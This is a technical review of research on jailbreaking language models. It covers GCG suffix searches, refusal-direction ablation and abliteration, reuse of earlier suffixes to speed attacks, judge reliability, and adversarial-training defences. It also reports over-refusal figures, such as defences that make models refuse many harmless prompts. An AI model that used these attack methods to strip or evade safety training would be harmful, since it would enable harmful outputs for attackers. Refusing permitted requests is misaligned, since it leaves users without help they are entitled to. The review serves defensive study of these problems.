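# Defences that keep jailbreak attacks from converging on shared compliance directions, and how well they are supported

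## Jailbreak attacks, activation directions and adaptive attackers

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, trying role-plays, invented personas or disguised requests until a chatbot answered. In 2023 researchers began to automate this process with programs that try thousands of small changes to a prompt and keep the ones that make the model more likely to comply. Jailbreak optimisation means any automated search of this kind.

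In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) reported that four quite different jailbreak attacks shifted a model's internal state in much the same direction, even though the prompts that different attacks produce can look nothing alike. If that holds generally, an attacker can reuse work from one request on the next, and a defender has a specific direction to protect. Several defences rely on this idea.

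### Refusal, and what the search minimises

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. After its first training, on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on example conversations and graded answers. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The model's refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, such as an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI.

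Because so much hangs on the first words of a reply, the usual search aims at them. The attacker picks a short compliant opening, in which the model agrees and starts on the task, and looks for prompt text that makes this opening likely. Write x for the altered prompt and t for the opening. The search minimises the loss

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model begins its reply with t. At a probability of one in a thousand the loss is about 6.9; at one half it is about 0.7; at certainty it is zero. The attacker is betting that a model which has begun to comply will carry on, since every later token depends on the earlier ones. Sometimes the bet fails, and the model opens agreeably and then refuses or rambles. A low loss is therefore only a sign of success, and researchers have to check the whole answer separately.

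The best-known search of this sort is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to the end of the request. Because tokens are discrete, it cannot improve the suffix through small continuous changes. Instead, it uses the model's gradients (the rates at which the loss would change with each input) to guess which token swaps might lower the loss, measures the true loss for a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished suffix is usually gibberish. The search is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a large comparison of attacks and models, needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for a single request to a model with 7 billion parameters.

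That is the effort needed for a suffix tuned to one request. The attacker can instead search for a single suffix that lowers the loss on many requests at once, which, if it works, is a universal attack. Mazeika and colleagues tested both versions on 19 open models. On ordinary harmful requests, the per-request suffixes succeeded 69.1% of the time on average and the shared suffixes 58.6%, but the gap varied widely and was largest on the models that resisted best. On Vicuna 7B, a weakly protected model, success fell only from 90.0% to 85.2%, while on Llama 2 70B it fell from 36.0% to 5.5%.

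A universal suffix is one string that works on many prompts. The convergence claim is instead about different strings that have similar effects inside the model, and stating it requires a way to compare internal states.

### Activations, directions and ablation

At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them, so the activations at the last tokens of the prompt, just before the reply begins, come to contain a good deal of information about what kind of reply will follow. Studies of refusal mostly examine the activations at these tokens.

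The standard way to find a direction in this space is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations at the same layer and token position in each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is the refusal direction. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the same direction but length 1. For example, if activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0).

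Refusal ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along that direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For the activation (4, 3), the dot product with (1, 0) is 4, so the formula subtracts (4, 0) and leaves (0, 3). The second number, which represents everything else the activation encodes in a real model, does not change. Yu and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different operation, which sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts, because activations on harmless prompts need not be zero along that direction. In the example that average is 1, so their version would leave (1, 3).

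Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. The activation (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8 with the refusal direction (1, 0) before ablation and 0 after. If an attack moves harmful prompts from (4, 3) to (1, 4) on average, its compliance direction is the mean shift, (−3, 1). This has a similarity of about 0.95 with the reversed refusal direction (−1, 0), so in this invented case the attack does nearly the same thing as ablation. Real values are harder to interpret because two random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A similarity of 0.3 can therefore be far above chance even though the two directions still differ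 a great deal.

### The single-direction finding of 2024

Much of the later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when that direction was ablated throughout the network. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Ablation did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge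 and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by up to 3.5 points.

Arditi and colleagues rightly called this an existence proof. They chose each direction because it worked, so their result shows that one direction can be enough to switch refusal off but doesn't rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find several refusal directions that stay independent of each other when one intervenes on them, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. It is also unclear what the original direction represents, since it might stand for harm or danger as much as for refusing. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness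 at the request itself and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. They also found that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence that guards a single direction may therefore leave other routes open, and may also miss a harmfulness signal it could use.

### What the attacker can reach

A claim about a defence means little unless the attacker is specified. The weakest attacker can only send text and read replies, like the user of a hosted chatbot. Even this attacker can automate the search for a working prompt, for example by having a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and can reuse attacks developed on other models. Mazeika and colleagues optimised suffixes on four open models and tried them on commercial ones. On one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the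 time, compared with 35.0% for plain requests with no attack. On a GPT-4 model from June 2023, the rate rose only from 10.0% to 14.0%. These systems are long out of date. A survey of jailbreak research by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) finds that recent models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, but that this does not make them robust to optimised attacks.

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, activations and gradients, but still attacks through a prompt. The basic form of GCG needs this access, as does any search that targets activations directly, looking for text that moves them off the refusal direction instead of text that makes a given opening to the model's response likely.

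An attacker who can edit a model's weights doesn't need a clever prompt. Anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it on harmful examples or remove its refusals by abliteration, which is refusal ablation usually made permanent in the weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that a suitable weight edit has exactly the same effect as ablating activations while the model runs, so attackers who can change activations at run time belong in the same class. These attackers also control everything around the model, so they can remove the developer's standing safety instructions. The weight edit succeeded on 22.6% of requests to Llama 2 7B with those instructions in place and on 79.9% without them. Attackers can also remove a filter that runs beside the model, so such a filter may protect a hosted service well but do nothing for weights that anyone can download.

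An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as well as their access. A static attack, such as a stored list of old jailbreak prompts, was fixed before its makers knew of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. For example, a filter that rejects improbable word sequences will stop most GCG suffixes because they are gibberish, but that result is no evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows of the filter and searches only among fluent sentences.

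Mazeika and colleagues left filters and similar add-ons out of their main comparison because each one needs its own adaptive attack, without which nobody can tell whether it is robust or just poorly tested. They considered defences inside the model's own weights easier to assess with a ready-made set of attacks. This seems only partly right. Running GCG afresh on a defended model does use that model's gradients, but it still optimises for the same compliant opening, so a defence could block that objective and remain vulnerable to a different one.

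### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge decides whether each answer counts as harmful compliance. The judge is nearly always another program, since people cannot read tens of thousands of answers.

*HarmBench* supplied a common set of requests for such tests. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, and Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. They found that changing the number of tokens a model generates for evaluation could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. They also trained a judge that agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, compared with 70% for the previously common method of searching answers for refusal phrases. Their standard counts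 an evident attempt as a success even if, for example, the resulting computer code contains errors. The ASR on *HarmBench* therefore measures a model's willingness to comply and is a poor guide to how much real harm its answers could do.

Agreement on ordinary answers does not guarantee agreement on answers that an attack has distorted. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models, used one automated judge to flag harmful answers, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged answers. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless (the percentages printed beside these counts are reversed). On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did on average "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". The sample is hard because the first judge had already flagged every answer in it. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge passed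 as safe, so the audit cannot measure how much harm judges miss. The evidence that judges inflate attack success is stronger, especially for attacks that sample many answers and keep the best. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will produce about ten false successes for an attack that draws 10,000 answers to the same request.

Judges also disagree with each other. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven of them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values between pairs ranging from 0.033 to 0.668. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two widely used judges each matched the human verdict on about 77% or 78% of 132 clear-cut answers, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which automated judges disagreed, so the figure understates their everyday accuracy. The same model may therefore have an ASR of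 10% under one judge and 20% under another. Comparisons within one study, with the same judge, answer length and number of tries, are much safer than comparisons across studies. They also need the undefended model as a baseline, because a low ASR behind a defence can be due more to the model's original training than to the defence, as Mia and colleagues point out.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the drawback that researchers most often weigh against a defence's gains, and they measure it with safe prompts that sound alarming. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models and counted both partial and full refusals of safe prompts. The defence that did best on safety, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before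 answering. It cut Gemma 2 9B's acceptance of unsafe requests from 11% to zero, but it could also make the model fully refuse more than half of the safe but sensitive-sounding prompts.

Milder safeguards also leave more harmless requests unanswered. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the undefended model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With either a separate guard model in front of it or a probe that reads activations from its middle layers, 26% went unanswered, and an added instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the figure to 39%. These rates are rough because there were so few prompts (the last could plausibly lie between 30% and 49%), but the increases from 8% are too large to put down to chance.

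Refusals of harmless requests may be hard to avoid in defences that work on refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Although the directions were distinct, steering the model along any of them produced a similar trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

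## The evidence that jailbreak optimisation converges on shared directions

Convergence could mean that one attack, such as GCG, pushes many different prompts in the same direction in activation space, or that unrelated attacks all do so. The first kind would be enough to let an attacker reuse work from one request on the next. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for this first kind in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, and they used the idea to build a faster attack.

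### The direction GCG takes

LeVi and colleagues measure an attack's compliance direction at the last token of the instruction and average it over all layers. They define it separately for each attack and each distribution of prompts, so GCG's direction on one set of requests may differ from another attack's direction, or from GCG's own direction on a different set.

They tracked this direction while GCG attacked Llama 2 7B on requests from *HarmBench*. The direction after 100 steps of the search had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the direction after 500 steps, and directions at checkpoints 100 steps apart had similarities of at least 0.95. When they added suffixes from these stages to other prompts, the resulting directions had similarities of at least 0.98. The direction moved further from the refusal direction as the search went on. Across six checkpoints, the loss and the similarity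 to the refusal direction had a correlation of 0.98.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares an average over many prompts at one stage with an average at another, so they show that GCG keeps moving in the same direction on average, but not how closely the individual prompts agree. Adding any gibberish string to a prompt also changes its activations, and this shared change would raise the similarity even if the suffix didn't help the attacker. The correlation of 0.98 is between two quantities that both drift in one direction during the search, and such quantities nearly always correlate.

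The closest evidence for individual prompts is a plot in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) computed the shift that each jailbreak caused on each prompt, then plotted the shifts in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Shifts from the same type of jailbreak clustered together. This is expected for a handwritten template, which adds the same words every time, but GCG's shifts also clustered even though each prompt had its own unreadable suffix. That supports LeVi and colleagues' reading, although a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the dimensions and doesn't measure how tight the cluster is.

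### Starting from earlier attacks

If GCG moves every prompt the same way, a suffix that worked on one request should be a good starting point for the search on another. Researchers had already noticed that reusing suffixes helps, but they chose which one to reuse arbitrarily or by hand. LeVi and colleagues automated the choice. They ran GCG separately on 25 requests and kept the 25 resulting suffixes. For each new request, they measured the loss with each suffix and started from the one with the lowest loss. They interpret a low initial loss as a sign that the suffix has already moved the prompt partway along the compliance direction.

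They tested this on 50 *HarmBench* requests that they had not used to prepare the suffixes. The table gives LeVi and colleagues' results for GCG on Llama 2 7B.

| Starting point | ASR | Median steps to success | Mean steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filler text | 50% | 185 | 212 |
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 | 324 |
| One of 25 earlier suffixes, chosen at random | 78% | 122 | 141 |
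| One of 25 earlier suffixes, chosen by initial loss | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| One of 5 shared suffixes, chosen by initial loss | 98% | 3 | 15 |
| A single universal suffix | 58% | 197 | 188 |

The third and fourth rows use the same 25 suffixes, so the difference between their results is due only to how the starting suffix was chosen. Choosing by initial loss cut the median number of steps to success from 122 to 2. Initial loss also predicted fairly well how many steps an attack would need. For each request, LeVi and colleagues ranked 18 starting points by initial loss and by steps to success. The median rank correlation was 0.74 on Llama 2, but only 0.46 on Vicuna 7B, where attacks succeed from almost any starting point.

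Recycling clearly works here, but the last row doesn't fit well with the idea of a single direction. If only one direction mattered, a single suffix trained on all 25 requests to push along it should have been an excellent starting point. It succeeded on 29 of the 50 requests, against 25 for the standard filler, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The shared suffix did much better when LeVi and colleagues let GCG consider more token swaps at each step, so part of the problem was probably that the search was too weak to find a good universal suffix.

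Another possible explanation is that choosing by initial loss helps mainly by avoiding weak suffixes, and that matching each suffix to the right kind of request adds little. LeVi and colleagues grouped the 25 preparatory requests into five clusters of similar requests and trained one shared suffix on each cluster. When used directly on Llama 2, two of these suffixes succeeded on 60% and 64% of requests, while the other three succeeded on 8% at most.

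Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, giving 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried them on the other requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. When their statistical model also accounted for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were, it explained 61% to 79%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. Even within a single model, suffixes did not transfer to every request. Transfer was common in Qwen 2.5 3B but sparse in Llama 3.2 1B, so even when successful attacks have similar average effects, a suffix that shifts one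 prompt enough to succeed may not shift another enough.

### How far to trust the 100%

LeVi and colleagues weakened the search by allowing GCG 16 candidate swaps at each step instead of the usual 512, which they said would emphasise the effect of the starting point. The advantage of their starting point over randomly chosen earlier suffixes did shrink as they raised the number of candidates to 64. The standard start still did worse than theirs when given another 500 steps.

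A bigger problem is how LeVi and colleagues measured success. They followed GCG's original test, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so an answer that rambles, repeats the question or changes the subject passes. They also had GPT-4 judge Llama 2's answers, but reported those results only in a chart whose scale ends at 20%. The recycled suffixes still did best, but apparently no starting point in the chart produced harmful answers to much more than a fifth of the requests. The 100% success rate therefore means that the model stopped using stock refusals on all 50 requests, and the two-step median measures how soon it stopped.

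The pattern also holds in other settings. Recycled suffixes saved steps on newer models such as Falcon 3 7B, and suffixes prepared on requests from AdvBench, an older collection, still worked well on *HarmBench*. On Vicuna, the standard start already succeeded 98% of the time, so recycling could only save steps, and it cut the mean from 85 to 27.

### What sharing saves the attacker

On Llama 2, a recycled start cuts the steps per successful request from 212 to 23, a saving of about 190. Preparing the 25 suffixes takes 25 runs of 500 steps, or 12,500 steps, which the attacker recovers after about 66 requests. For the 50 test requests alone, recycling would have taken more steps in total, roughly 13,600 against 10,600. For 500 requests it would take about 23,800 steps against 106,000, a saving of a little over three quarters. LeVi and colleagues' own estimate for 500 requests is 7 hours on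 a graphics processor with recycling and 32 hours without it.

This comparison understates the saving from recycling, because the step counts seem to leave out failed runs. Random tokens succeeded on 22% of requests with a median of 340 steps, but the median over all 50 requests would have been the full 500. If each failure counts as 500 steps, the standard start averages 356 steps per request, recycling breaks even after about 38 requests, and the saving on 500 requests is closer to sevenfold. The attacker would also get twice as many successes, at least by the keyword count. Checking 25 suffixes before each attack adds little computation, perhaps as much as one or two steps of the weakened search.

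The preparation also has to be done only once for each model. If someone publishes a set of good suffixes, later attackers can skip the 12,500 steps and save work from their first request.

From this, LeVi and colleagues conclude that eliminating compliance directions is vital to making models robust. They accept that jailbreaks might survive, but expect each to need "distinct optimization for each malicious prompt", which would take much more work. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it, since they never removed a direction from a model and attacked the result. The only defence they tried was a filter for improbable text, which made no difference to AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts.

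Their figures also suggest that stopping attackers from using recycled starts would bring only a modest benefit. By their timing, a successful attack takes nearly 4 minutes on one processor from the standard start, compared with about 25 seconds from a recycled one. That difference would matter to someone who wants thousands of answers but very little to someone who wants one. A defence that also made each separate search harder would be far more useful, but the shared direction gives no reason to expect that.

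LeVi and colleagues define a different direction for each attack and set of prompts, so it is also unclear which one a defender should remove. In their one test across attacks, on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, they used a GCG suffix to start an attack that directly optimises the numerical vectors behind the tokens. The attack needed a median of 14.5 steps, compared with 20 from the standard start and 10 from a start prepared with the same attack. Some of the benefit carried over, but they described it as limited and concluded that the two searches work quite differently.

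### Whether different attacks agree

The published version of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) covers 26 types of jailbreak, including role-plays, requests split into fragments, demands for a particular style and two versions of GCG. For each type that worked on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the shift it caused in a middle layer's activations at the last token of the instruction. On four weakly protected models, the vectors all had positive cosine similarities with each other, with means between 0.49 and 0.66. For comparison, they added a vector for translation into Italian, which does not jailbreak these models, and one for happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so the similarity among jailbreak vectors does not come only from a general tendency of activations to point in similar directions.

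They then tested whether the shared part has a causal effect. They took attacks that had succeeded, so the ASR began at 100%, and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations while the model ran. Vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped most attacks of other types, and GCG's vector stopped every attack tested on all three models for which they could build one. A random vector of equal length lowered the ASR to between 57% and 71%, partly because it sometimes derailed the answers. In the 2024 version, they also added vectors to the activations while the model processed plain harmful requests. Vicuna 13B complied 79% of the time with GCG's vector, compared with 3% with a random vector.

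Stopping an attack in this way doesn't prove that the attack worked through the same direction, because a strong enough push towards refusal might stop any attack. Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models and by 16 points on Qwen 1.5 14B, where the method stopped nearly every attack.

Yu and colleagues ran a more careful version of this experiment. They attacked three models with GCG, AutoDAN, handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, and kept only the prompts that succeeded. They then compared each attack's mean shift with the reversed refusal direction at every layer. The two aligned well above chance in all but the earliest layers. The chance baseline was the similarity to a direction computed from two random halves of the same prompts. They plotted these similarities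 but did not give the values in the text, so we can conclude only that the directions are clearly related.

For the causal test, they set the refusal component of each attacked prompt to the average it had on harmful prompts before any attack, and left everything else as it was. If â is that average along the unit refusal direction r̂, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + â r̂

In the two-number example from the introduction, an attack moves a prompt from (4, 3) to (1, 4). If the first number averages 4 for harmful requests, restoration gives (4, 4), which keeps the change in the second number. Yu and colleagues found that restoration effectively disabled all four attacks without making the models' writing worse. This is better evidence than subtracting a whole jailbreak vector, because restoration only returns one component to roughly its normal level for a harmful request. If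 the attacks had not changed that component, restoring it would have had little effect.

The experiment suggests that these attacks needed to lower the refusal component. It does not show whether lowering it was enough, or whether the attacks also relied on other changes that could not succeed alone. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treated ablation of the refusal direction as a general model of what attacks do, and built a training defence, ReFAT, on it. The work on HARC, another training defence, found that attacks differ.

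Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared successful attacks with failed ones in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, which neither study above did. They ran principal component analysis on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, kept the first two dimensions, and drew an "acceptance direction" from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one. This is close to a reversed refusal direction in that simplified space. Along this direction on Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests started 85.0 units from the harmless centre. Failed GCG prompts ended 72.6 units away on average, and successful ones 45.5.

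Successful attacks therefore tend to move prompts in the expected direction, but this movement does not guarantee success. PAIR's failures on the same model ended 37.5 units from the harmless centre, closer than GCG's successes. PAIR often makes a request look more innocent, so the model may represent the request as milder but still refuse it or answer it harmlessly. On Gemma 7B, PAIR's failures even ended slightly closer to the harmless centre than its successes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety training, since harmful and harmless prompts barely separated in their analysis of the model. However, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in Gemma 7B, so Lin and colleagues may have missed it by using only two principal components.

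Lin and colleagues also gave the attacks a new objective that rewards movement along the acceptance direction. On 520 requests from AdvBench, GCG's ASR rose from 41.0% to 69.4% on Llama 2 7B and from 26.2% to 62.3% on Llama 2 13B. They used the *HarmBench* judge, which makes these gains more meaningful than gains on a keyword count. An attacker who knows the direction can evidently use it to search better without needing earlier attacks. AutoDAN gained much less and did worse on Gemma. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its search, which they say relies too heavily on random variation to follow the new objective smoothly.

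### More than one direction

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also tested how much of the similarity between jailbreak vectors comes from a loss of perceived harmfulness. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, much as others build the refusal direction, and removed it from every jailbreak vector. The jailbreak vectors remained almost as similar as before, but on most models subtracting them became far less effective at stopping attacks. The table shows the average ASR they measured after subtracting each kind of vector.

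| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

On most of these models, harmfulness explains much of the effect but little of the geometric similarity. Two attacks can have a high cosine similarity mostly because of changes that have little to do with refusal, such as longer prompts or odd formatting. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the similarities of 0.9 and above that LeVi and colleagues report.

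The vector left after removing the harmfulness component still stopped more attacks than a random vector did, and on MPT 7B it accounted for nearly all of the effect. So the jailbreaks share at least one other useful component. Ball and colleagues caution that a single vector may not capture a model's whole representation of harmfulness, in which case some of it survived the removal. They also found that the jailbreaks that reduced perceived harmfulness the most were not the most successful. On Qwen, one role-play jailbreak barely reduced perceived harmfulness but still succeeded about 96% of the time.

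Ball, Hasrati and colleagues split the effect of a suffix into two numbers. If a prompt's activation moves from a to a′ when the suffix is added, the push is the drop along the refusal direction,

push = r̂ · a − r̂ · a′

and the orthogonal shift is the length of whatever change remains once that part is taken away. In the example above, a move from (4, 3) to (1, 4) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 1. Suffixes with a stronger push transferred to more requests, and requests that activated the refusal direction less to begin with were easier to jailbreak. The size of the orthogonal shift also predicted transfer, but they give it a "secondary and model-dependent role".

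This supports a modest version of the convergence claim, in which GCG suffixes work mainly through the refusal direction but other directions also contribute. The orthogonal shift can't identify those other directions because it measures only the combined length of the shift across all of them. Two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift may have moved the model in unrelated directions, and a defence that protects only the refusal direction would block none of them.

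Studies of refusal give more reason to expect such openings. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find cones of refusal directions, which means that blocking one direction need not block its neighbours. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how activations in Llama 3 8B changed as they trained it to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction governed refusal, but smaller ones corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories and could strengthen or weaken it. They also showed that removing certain trigger words from harmful requests could bypass the refusals the model had learned.

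None of this contradicts the restoration experiment by Yu and colleagues. Many upstream features could feed into one refusal signal, and restoring that signal would then stop an attack whichever features it acted on. But existing attacks were optimised against models with no defence protecting their main refusal direction, and a search takes whatever route lowers its loss fastest. The attacks' agreement is therefore evidence about the easiest route in today's models, but it is little evidence of where the same search would go if that route were closed.

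### From one model to another

LeVi and colleagues suggest that compliance directions might also carry over to other models, since the attacker controls them through text, but the evidence for this is weak. Lin and colleagues tested 100 attack results from Llama 2 7B on other models. With the acceptance-direction objective, GCG's results succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2 13B, 6% on Llama 3 8B and 15% on Vicuna 7B. On GPT-3.5 they succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary GCG's results. Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model represents harmfulness in its own way, so a search fitted closely to one model's activations finds text specific to that model.

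LeVi and colleagues report much higher figures for universal suffixes, which they trained on many requests at once. Their best version, trained on Vicuna, succeeded on 91% of requests to Llama 3 8B but only 29% to Llama 2. These figures are again based on keyword counts, and LeVi and colleagues give no rate for the same requests without an attack, so we can't tell how much harm the suffixes added.

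*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) is the broadest test. It examined how well triggers, which are optimised strings such as GCG suffixes, transferred among 13 open models, and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Models trained on preferences between answers were very hard to jailbreak even with triggers optimised on them directly, whereas models trained only to imitate example answers were easy to jailbreak, and most triggers optimised on those models also worked on new kinds of harmful request.

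Successful transfer also tends to go from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on the more easily jailbroken Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. A suffix strong enough to jailbreak a resistant model may also be strong enough to jailbreak a weaker one, even if the two share no common direction. Poor transfer protects a hosted model whose weights stay private, but not an open-weight model, because the attacker can make the suffixes on the target itself.

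## Adversarial training on prompts and on perturbed activations

If many attacks shift a model's activations in the same direction, developers can apply that shift during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Adversarial training works on this principle. Developers search for a change that makes the current model fail, adjust the weights so that the model behaves safely despite the change, and then repeat the search on the adjusted model.

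### The min-max objective

Let x be a harmful request, y a safe answer to it and θ the model's weights. Let B(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the training attack may use, for example x followed by any 20 tokens. For an altered prompt x′, the loss ℓ(x′, y) = −log p(y | x′) is low when the model is likely to give the safe answer. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average, over all pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(x′, y) ]

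The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the defence. Developers add a second loss on ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) call the first loss the adversarial loss and the second the utility loss.

Adversarial training should help close a shared route because every request runs through the same weights. If attacks on different requests shift the activations in similar ways, training the model to refuse one request after such a shift should also help it refuse others, including requests that never appeared in training. An attacker would then need another route, which the next inner search also tries to find. Training on a fixed list of old jailbreaks doesn't include this search for new routes.

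The argument fails if the inner search is too weak to get near the maximum, because the model then learns to resist only weak attacks. It also fails if B(x) leaves out attacks that real attackers use. For example, a model trained only on gibberish suffixes has not been trained on requests disguised as stories.

### R2D2 and its changing pool of prompts

The inner search takes the most compute. At 20 minutes per GCG suffix, 1,000 suffixes would take more than 300 hours on one processor, and every update to the model's weights would leave them slightly out of date. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside *HarmBench* in 2024, keeps a pool of attack prompts from earlier in training instead of starting each search from scratch. It draws prompts from the pool, uses GCG to update them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them.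 The pool therefore changes along with the model, and updating it takes a fraction of the compute needed for fresh attacks.

The method saves computation by reusing earlier suffixes, as LeVi and colleagues later did in attacks. Mazeika and colleagues reported that it gave the best robustness to GCG of any defence at the time. Because the model had trained on GCG, this result shows that the method worked as intended but is weak evidence about other attacks.

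### Shifting vectors instead of searching for text

A model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts these embeddings directly. The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type them, but they can change smoothly, which makes a damaging shift much easier to find than a damaging suffix. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the shift a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and scales it back if its length exceeds a limit ε.

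In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of this, CAT and CAPO, on models including Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They report that both versions matched or beat R2D2's trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Training on inputs that no text can produce apparently gave some protection against text attacks, even though a small shift around the original tokens is quite unlike a string of added gibberish.

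Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the shift to activations inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to try to protect models from failures that developers have no examples of. The inner layers process more abstract features than the embeddings do, so a single shift there may represent many differently worded prompts. They reported gains in vision, language understanding and text generation, including against new classes of attack and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They also found cases in which robustness training made a model more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

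Their version was untargeted, meaning that the inner attack only pushed the model away from the desired answer. A language model can fail in this way without doing anything harmful, for example by producing nonsense. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the attack a definite goal in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Write f(x) for the activations that a chosen layer computes from the request, y for a refusal and ỹ for a harmful answer. Each training step has two parts:

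1. Find the shift δ, no longer than ε, that minimises −log p(ỹ | f(x) + δ).
2. Keep that shift in place and adjust the weights to reduce −log p(y | f(x) + δ).

The first part resembles GCG's search for a compliant opening, but it changes activations instead of tokens. If the convergence claim is right, the average of these shifts should be very similar to a compliance direction, and the training finds it without anyone computing it beforehand. ReFAT, by Yu and colleagues, replaces the search with refusal ablation.

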